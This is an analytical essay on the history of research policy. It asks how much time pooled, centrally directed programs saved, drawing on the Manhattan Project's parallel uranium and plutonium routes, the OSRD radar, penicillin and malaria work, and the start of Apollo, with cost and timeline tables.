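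The project took its largest gamble at Hanford, in Washington state, where DuPont built three nuclear reactors to make plutonium, an artificial element that can also sustain a chain reaction. Each reactor was to run at 250,000 kilowatts. The only such plant DuPont could learn from was a 1,000-kilowatt reactor in Tennessee, which was cooled by air instead of water. The Chicago scientists wanted a water-cooled pilot of 10,000 or 20,000 kilowatts, but Groves's organisation didn't build one. The project also began industrial construction of K-25, the largest uranium plant, before anyone had tested its process on the gas it would use. In February 1944 Szilard gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than a fifty-fifty chance of running for a reasonable time and thought no better of K-25, but both plants worked.

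The dates give a rough idea of the time this saved. DuPont settled on the water-cooled design in February 1943, and the small Tennessee reactor started that November, so waiting just for that reactor to run would have taken nine months. Waiting for a water-cooled pilot, and for some experience with it, would have taken longer. The estimate assumes that the small reactor would have started on the same date anyway and that plutonium was the scarce item at the end, which seems right. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had no substantial amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium until late 1944 and 1945, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

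### Three uranium plants that became one process

Only 0.72% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways of doing this, but nobody could tell which would work on an industrial scale.

In the spring of 1942 Conant wrote to Bush that five methods for making bomb material looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make one six months or a year slower than another. If the project dropped some of them at that point, he said, it might unknowingly be "betting on the slower horse". This is the clearest contemporary estimate of how much time the parallel approaches could save, and it is much smaller than the years people often attribute to them.

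The project built two large plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, used magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, since the lighter ones curve more sharply. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. The managers treated the plants as rivals. Plutonium was a third route and a backup for both. It was easy to separate chemically from uranium, but almost nobody knew anything about it. The Chicago laboratory studied twelve chemical processes for separating it.

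By the spring of 1944 neither uranium plant was enriching the metal enough, and the project had met none of its first delivery dates. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then suggested using thermal diffusion, a method the project's leaders had discarded at the beginning. In thermal diffusion, the lighter uranium atoms in a liquid compound drift towards a hot wall and the heavier ones towards a cold wall. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on the method for the Navy, outside the project. His plant couldn't make bomb material, but Oppenheimer saw that it could enrich uranium slightly, giving the other plants a better starting material.

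Natural uranium is 0.72% uranium-235, so the electromagnetic plant had to process at least 139 kilograms of it to get one kilogram of uranium-235. Slightly enriching the starting material, to 1.44%, would halve that amount and let the same machines turn out roughly twice as much product.

Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. To save time, the new plant, S-50, took its power from K-25's power station. S-50 and K-25 both started production in early 1945 and at first fed Y-12 separately. By February the planners expected that it would be best to send uranium from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12. K-25's performance in April confirmed this.

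Lenfle uses the episode to correct the standard account of parallel approaches, in which Nelson and later economists assumed that a manager starts several, learns more about them and keeps the best. Lenfle finds that Groves and Oppenheimer did this only until mid-1944, and that it led them to a dead end. They got out by adding an approach they had rejected, combining approaches they had set up as rivals, and moving people between them. He thinks the decision to use thermal diffusion very probably saved the uranium route.

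He also explains when managers can do this. The three uranium plants made the same product at different strengths, so the output of one could go into the next without redesign. Managers could not combine the uranium and plutonium routes in this way and had to finish both. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* finds a quite different style in the Navy's Polaris missile program, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process.

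Lenfle studied only one project, relied on published histories, and did not estimate how much later the uranium would have arrived without S-50. But the order of events supports his conclusion, as does the cost of S-50, which was under 1% of the project's total.

The episode is mixed evidence about pooling. One commander controlled the sites, the power supply and the contractors, so he could rearrange them within months, which separate companies would have found harder. Yet the idea survived because the Navy was paying for it independently. If the Manhattan Project had controlled all American uranium research, its leaders might have ended the work when they rejected the idea.

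### How the plutonium gun failed

Los Alamos worked on three bomb designs from 1943. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to start the chain reaction. In the implosion design, explosives around a plutonium core crush it. A small group also studied the "Super", a much more powerful bomb based on fusing light atoms, which Oppenheimer didn't expect to finish during the war. Implosion was the backup to a plutonium gun, which got most of the effort because a gun that worked for plutonium would need only small changes to work for uranium.

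Plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own. If this happens too often, the chain reaction starts before the two pieces of a gun-type bomb have come together, and the bomb fizzles. The first samples, made in a particle accelerator in Berkeley, seemed to split rarely enough for this design. In April 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium from the Tennessee reactor, and it split five times as often as the Berkeley samples. By July the scientists were sure that a plutonium gun would never work. The project now had no working design for a plutonium bomb and too little uranium for a uranium gun.

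Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks and put implosion first. But he told Groves on 18 July that the scientists might have misread the new measurements, so for the next month the laboratory had to be able to return to the gun without losing more than a month. To make the core collapse evenly from every side, the implosion team had to solve new problems in explosives, detonators and the flow of metal under pressure. They settled on the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully on 16 July.

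When the gun design failed, the small group working on implosion as a backup already had up to 16 months of results, including important suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann in the autumn of 1943. Without those results the plutonium bomb would have come later, by at most 16 months and probably less, since a large team could have repeated the work faster.

The uranium gun bomb and the implosion bomb were ready about two weeks apart. In his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) expected the gun bomb around 1 August. Scientific difficulties had already ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring. If the project had abandoned either route in 1942, the first bomb would have been ready at nearly the same time, unless the other route could have used the money to go faster.

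With hindsight, having both routes was mainly insurance, because in 1944 either one could have failed completely. If Szilard was right to give Hanford and K-25 even odds each, and the risks were independent, there was a 75% chance that at least one would work, and Y-12 raised that chance further. The second route also produced more bombs. Goldberg says that the Hiroshima bomb used all the uranium-235 the plants had separated by then, and that there wouldn't have been enough for another of its kind before January 1946. By August 1945 Hanford was making enough plutonium for three implosion bombs a month.

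### Where the money went

The costs show how much of the program was construction. The table uses figures from Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), which match those in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. These figures run to the end of 1945, which may be why the total is below the $2.2 billion in histories that go up to 1946. The last column gives the share of each cost that the project's official historians count as "plant". They don't define the word, but Wellerstein thinks it covers construction and other one-off costs.

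| Site or activity | Purpose | Cost in 1945 dollars | Share of total | Spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion of uranium | $512 million | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation of uranium | $478 million | 25% | 63% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion of uranium | $16 million | 1% | 68% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities and the small reactor's laboratory | $183 million | 10% | 62% |
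| Hanford | Plutonium | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | Research at other sites | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | Backup in case graphite failed in the reactors | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
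| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks that secrecy helped to hide the importance of industry. Officials could publish the physics after the war because physicists everywhere already knew much of it, but they left out the engineering.

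The table also shows that parallel work costs far less at the design stage than at the factory stage. Los Alamos pursued three bomb designs for a total of $74 million, while the two main uranium plants cost $990 million. Klein's advice to keep options open while they are cheap fits the bomb designs easily. But Groves built both uranium plants at full size because he thought time mattered more than money, and he then found that he needed both.

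The Manhattan Project's spending is mostly evidence about scale-up rather than discovery. Before the Army took over, scientists in university laboratories had discovered fission and plutonium and worked out that a bomb could be small, with far less money. The main exception is implosion, a hard new scientific problem that the project solved during the war, and the solution depended on the concentration of people at Los Alamos.

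### Secrecy between the laboratories

In the simple model of a merger, pooled teams gain because they see each other's results. The Manhattan Project limited this gain through compartmentalisation, which gave each person only the information needed for their own task. The research agencies had adopted strict compartmentalisation from the military in 1940, and Szilard dates the ban on free discussion between the uranium groups to that autumn. Groves, whom people usually associate with the policy, was alarmed by the poor security he found in 1942 and enforced compartmentalisation across the whole project.

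Szilard's memo contains the most detailed argument that this delayed the bomb. At Columbia, he and Enrico Fermi worked on the physics of fission while Urey worked on separating uranium, and the rules kept them from talking enough. As a result, he wrote, nobody in America put the two halves together and saw that a small bomb was possible. British physicists, who could talk freely to each other, did. He also listed these losses:

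- The ban on his talks with the physicist Edward Teller cost six months in realising how important it was to purify plutonium.
- He didn't know that Urey's project had a uranium compound that firms could turn into metal with magnesium, so a method that could have started in 1941 started in mid-1942.
- Work on the centrifuge, another way of separating uranium, slowed down because engineers at the Westinghouse company couldn't tell important colleagues what it was for.

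He thought the largest loss was the better separation methods that informed scientists would have invented, though he couldn't list them. He gave no total for the delay.

The six months on plutonium purity probably made little difference. Purity mattered mainly for the plutonium gun, and the laboratory began closing its purification program when it abandoned the gun in July 1944. The delay in making uranium metal looks more serious. The first reactor, in Chicago, started on 2 December 1942, two days after the pure materials became available, so it would probably have started sooner if the metal had been made earlier. The missed insight about the small bomb is the most persuasive item, because the MAUD report had an immediate effect when it arrived.

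Szilard also complained about central decisions that had nothing to do with secrecy. Four months went to a contract with an engineering firm that the scientists had considered unsuitable from the start. In September 1942 an executive committee moved the experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, which in his view delayed it by another five months. Plutonium from that reactor revealed the problem with the gun design in April 1944. Szilard couldn't have known this when he wrote in February, but it strengthens his complaint. If the reactor had started five months earlier, Los Alamos might have switched to implosion around February 1944 instead of July.

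In choosing a cooling system for the Hanford reactors, a single authority nearly eliminated the approach that it later needed. Officials told the Chicago laboratory to develop only systems that could deliver plutonium by the spring of 1944, and most of the support went to a helium-cooled design. Wigner kept working on water cooling with one engineer and a few physicists. DuPont chose helium in November 1942, met the difficulties that the scientists had predicted, and switched to Wigner's design in February 1943. According to Szilard, the water-cooled design would not have existed if the scientists had obeyed the directive.

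Several facts weaken his case. The memo gives one side of a quarrel, and the managers had overruled him. The delays he describes can't be added up, because some happened at the same time and only a delay to the slowest part of the work would have delayed the bomb. He was too pessimistic about pilot plants. By his own account, the scientists could also organise things badly. When the Army stopped the design of a heavy-water reactor in 1943, Fermi and Wigner told him they didn't regret it, because the Chicago laboratory was running the work so poorly.

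*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) defends Groves on broader grounds, arguing that he understood the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that Goldberg also rejected the common picture of Groves as a small-minded bureaucrat. A DuPont welder didn't need to know nuclear physics to do a good job, and neither did most of the project's workforce, over 130,000 people by the National Park Service's count. Szilard was mostly writing about a few dozen leading scientists.

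The security argument for compartmentalisation was also better than Szilard allowed. He wrote that no scientist had ever betrayed a government he worked for in wartime, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, was already passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs's case shows that the danger was real, but it doesn't show that compartmentalisation worked, since the rule didn't stop him.

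Los Alamos offers a partial comparison, because Oppenheimer let all its scientific staff attend a weekly colloquium about the whole project. Groves accepted this mainly for morale. The laboratory later reorganized in two weeks when the plutonium gun design failed. The colloquium does not deserve all the credit, since the staff also had an unusual director and nearly unlimited resources. Still, the sharing that pooling is supposed to bring happened mostly inside this one laboratory, while the other sites had a common budget and commander but knew little about each other's work.

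### How much time the project saved

Nobody knows when the United States would have built a bomb without the Manhattan Project, and the forecasts of the time are a poor guide. The MAUD Committee's estimate of two years implied a bomb in mid-1943, and Roosevelt's advisers thought in 1942 that 1944 was possible. The project finished later than both dates, but this isn't evidence that pooling slowed it down, because the forecasters had badly misjudged the industrial problem. The American committee's cost estimate, for example, was about fourteen times too low.

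Lenfle thinks that with less time pressure the managers would probably have done more basic research first, and the bomb would then have been years away. This is reasonable, but it compares the project with a leisurely program, which a country at war was unlikely to run. A more relevant comparison is a well-funded but cautious program, with the same scientists and the usual order of research, pilot plant and factory. Compared with that program, the nine months at Hanford are a plausible minimum for the time saved. The uranium plants would also have needed pilots, so the uranium route would not have made up the lost time. The project probably saved a year or more.

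This part of the time saving came from spending money that the government was willing to lose. It is the best-supported finding because the dates of the decisions and the cost of the plants are on record. The saving from parallel approaches is the next best supported. Conant estimated it at six months to a year, and events in 1944 showed that the risk he described was real, though the two routes finished close together.

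The value of a single command is harder to judge. Groves and Oppenheimer needed it to make the rapid changes of 1944, and Lenfle considers strong central management indispensable to the way they worked. But central decisions also delayed the experimental reactor and almost ended the water-cooled design, and the Army achieved little in the three months it was in command before Groves arrived. Any net gain seems to have depended on who was in charge and whether that person could change course.

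The value of giving the Manhattan Project priority over other weapons programs is unknown. The project could hardly have kept its schedule without that priority, but the other programs probably lost some of the time that Groves gained.

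## Program history: radar and the US wartime research office

Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran the atomic bomb work until the Army took it over, along with dozens of other research programs, of which radar was the largest. Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD is sometimes a better model for later problems than the Manhattan Project, because it had many goals and organised the work on each one differently. Unlike the bomb project, it therefore allows a comparison of programs that pooled their work to different degrees under the same leaders and in the same war.

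### Central choices, scattered work

On 12 June 1940, with France collapsing, Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on new weapons. Roosevelt agreed and on 27 June set up the National Defense Research Committee with Bush as chairman. The committee had eight members and no staff. At its first meeting, on 2 July, it decided to pay universities and firms to do the research instead of doing it itself. This was a radical step because the federal government then paid for very little outside research except in agriculture.

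The committee signed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but it had no responsibility for medicine, did little engineering, and coordinated poorly with the military's own researchers. On 28 June 1941, more than five months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt placed it under a larger body, OSRD, which had Bush as director, money from Congress and a medical branch. Spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after. By mid-1946 the office had spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts, a little over a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost.

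The office decided centrally what to work on. Most ideas came from its specialist sections, where scientists met officers who knew the problems in the field. A section drew up a plan with a cost, a duration and possible contractors, the committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. He required first that a project help win the current war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. The office also ranked projects to decide which got scarce materials and scientists. Scientists were harder to get than money, and by October 1941 the office's research already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists.

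Outside contractors did the research, and the 19 divisions that supervised them worked fairly independently. A typical contract named a problem in general terms, set a date for the final report, and left the method to the contractor. It ran for a short term, such as six months, and both sides understood that the office would extend it if the work went well. The office could review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent, so contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract. This saved time on every project, and any funder with simple enough procedures could do the same without merging anything.

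Gross and Sampat describe the office as "centralized in direction but decentralized in performance". The work was somewhat less decentralized than the phrase suggests, since ten universities received 61.5% of the contract money and ten firms another 12.5%. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23%. Bush's colleagues expected complaints about this, but they wanted contractors who could start quickly with the fewest new staff and buildings.

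The office shared results unevenly. Its medical branch held meetings of researchers and circulated progress reports, while the weapons divisions, for security reasons, told each other only what the work required. Rival laboratories also remained independent of the office. Bush had promised Roosevelt to supplement the military's laboratories, not replace them, and the Naval Research Laboratory treated his committee as a competitor. Divisions within the office also fought over projects, such as the use of radar to aim guns.

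Firms also had to be willing to share, and several refused to sign the first contracts because these let the government decide who would own any invention. After long negotiations, the office let most firms patent their inventions and took only a free licence for military use. It kept ownership of inventions where the government had paid for a whole new laboratory, as it did for radar.

### Radar before the war

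Radar detects ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Researchers in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were working on it separately by the early 1930s. Within the United States, the Navy and the Army also worked separately.

*Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an Office of the Secretary of Defense study of wartime radar and atomic weapons, describes the Navy's work on radar. Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory, got promising results in 1922, but the Navy Department paid little attention. In 1930 they asked for money to study how aircraft disturbed radio signals. They made little progress until 1933, when they switched from a continuous signal to short pulses. Late in 1934 their assistant Robert Page detected an aircraft a mile away.

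By April 1936 the radar's range was nine miles, but the set needed an antenna almost 250 feet long, which no ship could use. A shorter wavelength allows a smaller antenna, so the engineers moved to about 1.5 metres, close to the limit of existing vacuum tubes. They also invented a switch that let one antenna both send and receive.

In late 1938 the Navy's Bureau of Engineering told the Naval Research Laboratory to stop improving its radar design and build a prototype. The bureau had also secretly hired the electronics company RCA to build a competing set. At sea trials in January 1939 the laboratory's set detected aircraft up to 48 miles away and kept working through gunfire, while RCA's had difficulty detecting anything beyond five miles. The Navy then ordered 20 sets of the laboratory's design, with RCA building at least the first six, and received the first in May 1940. The Navy had thus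 tested two approaches in parallel and gone from trials to delivery in 16 months, in peacetime and before Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee existed.

The Army's Signal Corps began its own work in the early 1930s with little money. It detected an aircraft seven miles away in December 1936, and five months later it used radar to aim a searchlight at aircraft for an audience that included the secretary of war. According to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022), the Army's radar in 1940 used a wavelength of 3 metres, twice the Navy's.

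The Office of the Secretary of Defense's study attributes the slow American progress partly to a lack of central direction, but some of its other evidence suggests other causes. It reports that in 1939 the American and German prototypes were better than almost every British set, and that Britain was ahead because it had built a system for passing radar reports quickly to its fighter aircraft. It also reports that nobody in the United States felt any urgency about radar until war broke out in Europe. The United States gained both central direction and a sense of urgency in 1940, so the American case alone can't separate their effects.

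### From the magnetron to a laboratory of 4,000

Engineers wanted to use much shorter wavelengths, known as microwaves, because these locate a target more precisely and need only a small antenna, which an aircraft can carry. But they had no way to generate microwaves with enough power. The magnetron, a vacuum tube dating from 1916, had seemed unpromising. In *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, Brittain (1985) recounts how the British physicists John Randall and Henry Boot developed a version with hollow cavities, which the British company General Electric built in its laboratory at Wembley.

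In September 1940 a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard, a government science adviser, took the cavity magnetron to the United States as part of an exchange of military secrets. The device was about the size of a bar of soap, and when the Americans switched it on on 6 October, it produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.

Bush's committee was prepared because it already had a Microwave Committee under Alfred Loomis, who owned a private laboratory. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history, Loomis's group and the British visitors worked out the basic structure of an American program in three weeks. They placed it at MIT, which had some microwave specialists, could attract more, and was close to the sea and an airport. Officials called the new laboratory the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose.

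Research began on 10 November, months before MIT had a final contract. According to ibiblio, the first three projects were a radar to help fighters find enemy aircraft, a radar to aim guns, and a long-range radio navigation system. By January 1941 the staff were testing sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems.

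The table compares this with the Navy's earlier work.

| Step | Navy radar at 1.5 metres | Microwave radar at 10 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1930: engineers ask for money | October 1940: Americans test the British magnetron |
| First working set | Late 1934 | January 1941 |
| Military asks for sets | 1939 | February 1941 |
| Sets enter use | May 1940 | 1942–43, for aiming anti-aircraft guns |
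| Time from start to use | About 10 years | Between 15 and 38 months |
| Time from first working set to use | About 5½ years | Between 1 and 3 years |

The final date for microwave radar is the least certain entry. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's study dates the 10-centimetre gun sets only to 1942–43 and doesn't separate American sets from British ones. Even so, the microwave work clearly went several times as fast. It produced the SCR-584, among other sets, which replaced an older gun-aiming radar that the Germans had learned to jam. The American Physical Society quotes an account that the SCR-584 caught the Germans unprepared.

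But this comparison unfairly favors the Radiation Laboratory. The Navy's engineers had to work out pulses, receivers and the antenna switch, while the MIT physicists started with those ideas and with examples of British airborne radar. The Navy was also not at war in the 1930s. The fairest figure for the Navy is probably the 16 months between its sea trials and its first delivery, since by then it had a working design and wanted the sets. By that measure, the two programs were much closer in speed.

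### What the magnetron, the laboratory and the money each did

The magnetron, a gift from Britain, accounts for most of the laboratory's early speed. The physicists had radar sets on the roof two months after they started, when the laboratory was still small and had no signed contract, so its later size and budget cannot be the reason. German researchers also wanted shorter wavelengths but gave them up, partly because they had no generator powerful enough. American firms and universities might or might not have invented one within a year or two, so the time the gift saved is unknown.

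Britain and the United States ran separate radar programs and pooled their results. The magnetron reached Bush this way, as did the MAUD report on the atomic bomb, and in each case the British result moved an American program forward faster than any change in the program's own organisation had. Later, each country kept staff in the other to continue the exchange, and the Radiation Laboratory ran a branch in Britain.

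The argument for a single laboratory is that a radar set's parts have to fit together, and that engineers improve the set by building a version, testing it and changing it. Gross and Sampat contrast this sequence with the parallel approaches in the fission and malaria programs. They suggest that OSRD could work in sequence on radar because the basic science was already well advanced, especially once the Americans had the magnetron.

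As the laboratory grew, some people thought it was becoming too large and proposed dividing the microwave work among several universities. Bush's committee refused because it thought this would make the work less efficient and harder to coordinate and keep secret. Henry Guerlac, a historian of wartime radar, adds that some kinds of fundamental research could have been dispersed more easily. The committee did move radar countermeasures, such as jamming, to a separate laboratory at Harvard because this work needed different staff and tighter security. That laboratory grew to about 800 people.

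This is good evidence of what the managers believed, but no one ran a dispersed American microwave program of similar size for comparison. Much of what is known comes from people who took part, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had their own policy aims when they wrote about the office.

The laboratory's most visible contribution to speed was in manufacturing. Its managers had expected to give a manufacturer a rough working model and leave production to the company. That failed because few companies could make radar equipment, most of those were busy with other war orders, and hundreds of subcontractors had to learn the work from scratch. So companies began sending engineers to MIT to study each device and prepare the drawings. Representatives of the company, the laboratory and the military then met often to settle designs and schedules, though the organisations remained separate.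 In the last years of the war, a manufacturer's engineers often worked on a project from start to finish.

MIT received about $100 million for radar research over the whole war, but the office had spent only $28 million on radar by April 1943, so at least 70% of MIT's money came after that date. By then the core technology had made substantial progress and the laboratory was moving towards engineering and production. The military then bought more than $3 billion of radar, about 30 times what the MIT research cost. The money paid for many kinds of radar and large numbers of sets, but it probably had little effect on the date of the first one.

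For the first microwave sets, the rough order of importance was the magnetron, the laboratory, then the money. For the thousands of sets that followed, the order was probably the reverse. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's study credits the new agencies and the laboratory with "a tremendous boost to the American radar program", which seems right for the period after October 1940. It also lists British technology and operational experience among the causes.

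### Penicillin and malaria

OSRD ran its medical programs quite differently. The table sets them beside radar, with figures from Gross and Sampat.

| Program | Who did the work | Approaches | Result during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | One main laboratory at MIT, one at Harvard for jamming, and many manufacturers | One line of development, improved step by step | More than 100 systems |
| Natural penicillin | An Agriculture Department laboratory and eventually about 20 firms | One known drug, with several firms working on how to make it | Mass production |
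| Synthetic penicillin | Nine firms, two universities and the Agriculture Department | A backup to the natural drug | None |
| Malaria | Universities and firms across the country | More than 14,000 compounds tested in animals | Wide use of a drug that already existed |

By 1941, scientists at Oxford had purified penicillin but couldn't make enough for human trials, and British drug companies were too stretched by the war to help. Howard Florey, one of the scientists, went to the United States, where the chairman of the office's medical branch promised to do everything possible to speed up production.

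The problem was how to grow the penicillin mould in quantity, and companies knew more about that than the government did. The research office persuaded four reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them, and obtained antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. The companies initially paid for the work themselves. A different agency, the War Production Board, later led the building of large plants and provided equipment, expertise and some funding.

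By Gross and Sampat's figures, firms made 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942 and 425 million in December 1943. Monthly output reached 117.5 billion units by mid-1944 and almost 650 billion a year later. One patient needed about a million units, so a month's supply could treat about 40 patients in 1942, 425 at the end of 1943, and almost 650,000 by the summer of 1945. Gross and Sampat also say that by 1943 there was enough for Allied troops and civilians, which can't be right if the December figure is correct. On these numbers, penicillin became plentiful only in 1944, and the increase came from building plants.

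The office supported work on synthetic penicillin in case the mould couldn't supply enough. Several leading firms were already working on it, so the office gave them contracts without funding, mainly to get them to share information and license patents to each other. Some scientists promised results within months, but the chemistry was much harder than they expected, and the office closed the program once natural production succeeded.

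The backup may even have caused delay. Firms deciding whether to build plants for natural penicillin had to consider that a synthetic version might soon make the plants worthless, and this risk allegedly slowed their investment. The economic models of parallel approaches leave out this effect because they assume that one buyer pays for everything. The Manhattan Project avoided this problem because the government bore the risk on every route. Where private firms pay for the factories, a government that funds a rival method may need to promise the firms compensation.

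In its malaria program, the office pooled more information than in any other program while centralizing less of the work. Malaria threatened to put whole divisions in hospital, and in 1942 Japan's capture of Java cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. Chemists could make and test compounds independently, so the office left the work scattered and concentrated on collecting the results in a central survey, which eventually covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions. Many firms contributed without a formal contract, and some only on condition that the office kept their data confidential. Bush wanted more disclosure, but the program's leader was more concerned with protecting the firms.

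After the animal tests, 80 compounds went on to human tests. The search led to chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war but arrived too late for the troops. They instead took atabrine, a German invention already sold in the United States before the war. Soldiers had avoided it because of its side effects. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur essentially ordered his men to take it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944.

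The largest parallel search of the four contributed nothing to the war effort through its main aim, while a much smaller study of an old drug, atabrine, contributed a great deal. It would be unfair to call the search a mistake, since nobody knew in 1942 that atabrine would prove acceptable. But it shows that the number of approaches is a poor guide to when a usable result will arrive if each candidate still has to pass a long series of tests.

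Gross and Sampat infer from these cases that the office's rule was to concentrate work whose parts depend on each other and spread out work that divides easily. They also think coordination can be useless or even harmful where researchers have little to learn from each other, particularly when time is short and managers are overstretched. The rule is plausible, but they worked it out from the office's choices and don't test whether the opposite choices would have been slower.

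### The industry that radar left behind

The Radiation Laboratory continued to influence industry after it closed in 1945. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, summarise research with Maria Roche on how the laboratory contributed to the later radar and electronics industries. It left behind technical knowledge, trained people, organisations with experience in a new field, and companies that could manufacture the equipment. The military also remained a large and reliable customer, which Gross and Sampat consider crucial. Gross and Roche (2024) continue this research in *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*.

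Wartime secrecy slowed some later discoveries. The US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and at the peak it did so for more than half of the applications in fields such as radar and atomic energy, and for up to 90% in some. Gross found that these orders kept sensitive technology out of sight as intended, but also drove firms that didn't supply the government away from the affected subjects and held back inventions that would have built on the secret ones. This evidence helps show whether a crash program speeds up later discoveries, but it doesn't measure how much sooner wartime radar arrived.

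### How far the example extends

The office had advantages that are hard to reproduce. Its budget was effectively unlimited, and as a new office it had no old rules to follow. Bush could go directly to the president. With more than ten million men drafted into the armed forces, nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in danger, and leading researchers dropped their own work to help. The military was also the main customer for almost everything the office produced. Research on climate technology, by comparison, has to serve many kinds of private buyers around the world who have already paid for the equipment they use.

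The office also relied on existing science. Its leaders thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and they mostly funded people to apply what was known. Radar rested on decades of work with radio waves, and the search for antimalarial drugs followed German research from between the wars. These examples are less informative about programs that need a new scientific idea, although the office funded some fundamental research on fission because the possible result was so important.

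The largest difference between the wartime office's day and the present is in the research system. In 1940 the federal government spent between a tenth and a hundredth of what the office later spent on research, and no agency had a full list of the country's laboratories until Bush's committee made one. Central direction therefore mostly added new money and information, and took little away from anyone. The United States now has thousands of firms that could do funded research, up from hundreds, and nearly 300 active research universities, up from dozens. Much more of the world's research also takes place in other countries. A new central office would have to redirect organisations that already have their own funders, plans and ways of sharing results.

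*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the responses to the two crises in detail. Gross and Sampat consider the lack of a standing American agency to coordinate research in an emergency a gap. They think a single office with a broad set of projects might have done better against COVID-19 than a government effort focused on vaccines, but they accept that the response may have been dispersed because research capacity is now dispersed.

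## Comparisons between countries: the moon race and the rival bomb and radar programs

Nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project or the Radiation Laboratory with the work dispersed, so historians compare pooled programs with divided ones in rival countries and attribute the difference in results to pooling.

The moon race is the usual example. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first human in 1961, but American astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969 and no Soviet cosmonaut ever did. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* describes NASA as a centralized system and the Soviet program as more like a competitive market under socialism.

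The rivals differed in wealth and war damage as well as organisation. In the 1960s the American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union had lost far more in the Second World War. In 1943 the American economy was about three times the size of Germany's and seven times the size of Japan's, and American laboratories were not being bombed. In each of these contests the richer country had the more pooled program, so either its wealth or its pooling could explain the result. To separate the two, we need a close look at what went wrong in the losing program, or a case in which a poorer country pooled its work.

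### Apollo: a deadline, money and an end to arguments

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to support a crewed moon landing by the end of the 1960s. By then NASA had sent one astronaut into space, for 15 minutes, but engineers had been working since the late 1950s on the F-1, the engine that later powered the moon rocket. NASA's long-range plan of 1959 had put a crewed landing some time after 1970, and President Eisenhower had been unwilling to pay for one. The landing therefore came at least a year and a half sooner than NASA had expected on its earlier budget.

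Pooling can't explain that gain, because NASA was already a single agency when Kennedy gave it a deadline and more money. In 1957 the Army, Navy and Air Force were each building rockets. The Navy's rocket blew up on the pad that December in its first attempt to launch a satellite, and the Army put one into orbit eight weeks later. NASA opened in 1958 and took over the Army's rocket engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, in 1960.

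NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at $5.9 billion, more than 4% of federal spending and, by Berg and Ho's figure, about 0.8% of GDP. In 1973 NASA put the total cost of Apollo at $25.4 billion. About 400,000 people worked on the program at its height, most of them at some 20,000 companies and universities.

For Apollo, NASA borrowed systems management, a method for coordinating large engineering projects, from the missile programs. Erickson (2018) traces it from the firm Ramo-Wooldridge through the Polaris, Atlas, Titan and Thor missiles to Apollo. Several of those missiles had been rivals, so the method had already been tested in a divided and very well-funded effort.

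NASA's engineers argued for more than a year about how to reach the moon. They could send one enormous rocket straight to the surface, assemble a ship in Earth orbit from several launches, or leave the main ship circling the moon while a small lander went down and came back. The last method, lunar orbit rendezvous, needed only one Saturn V launch because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home never had to land. Many engineers thought it too dangerous, since a failed rendezvous would strand the crew far from help.

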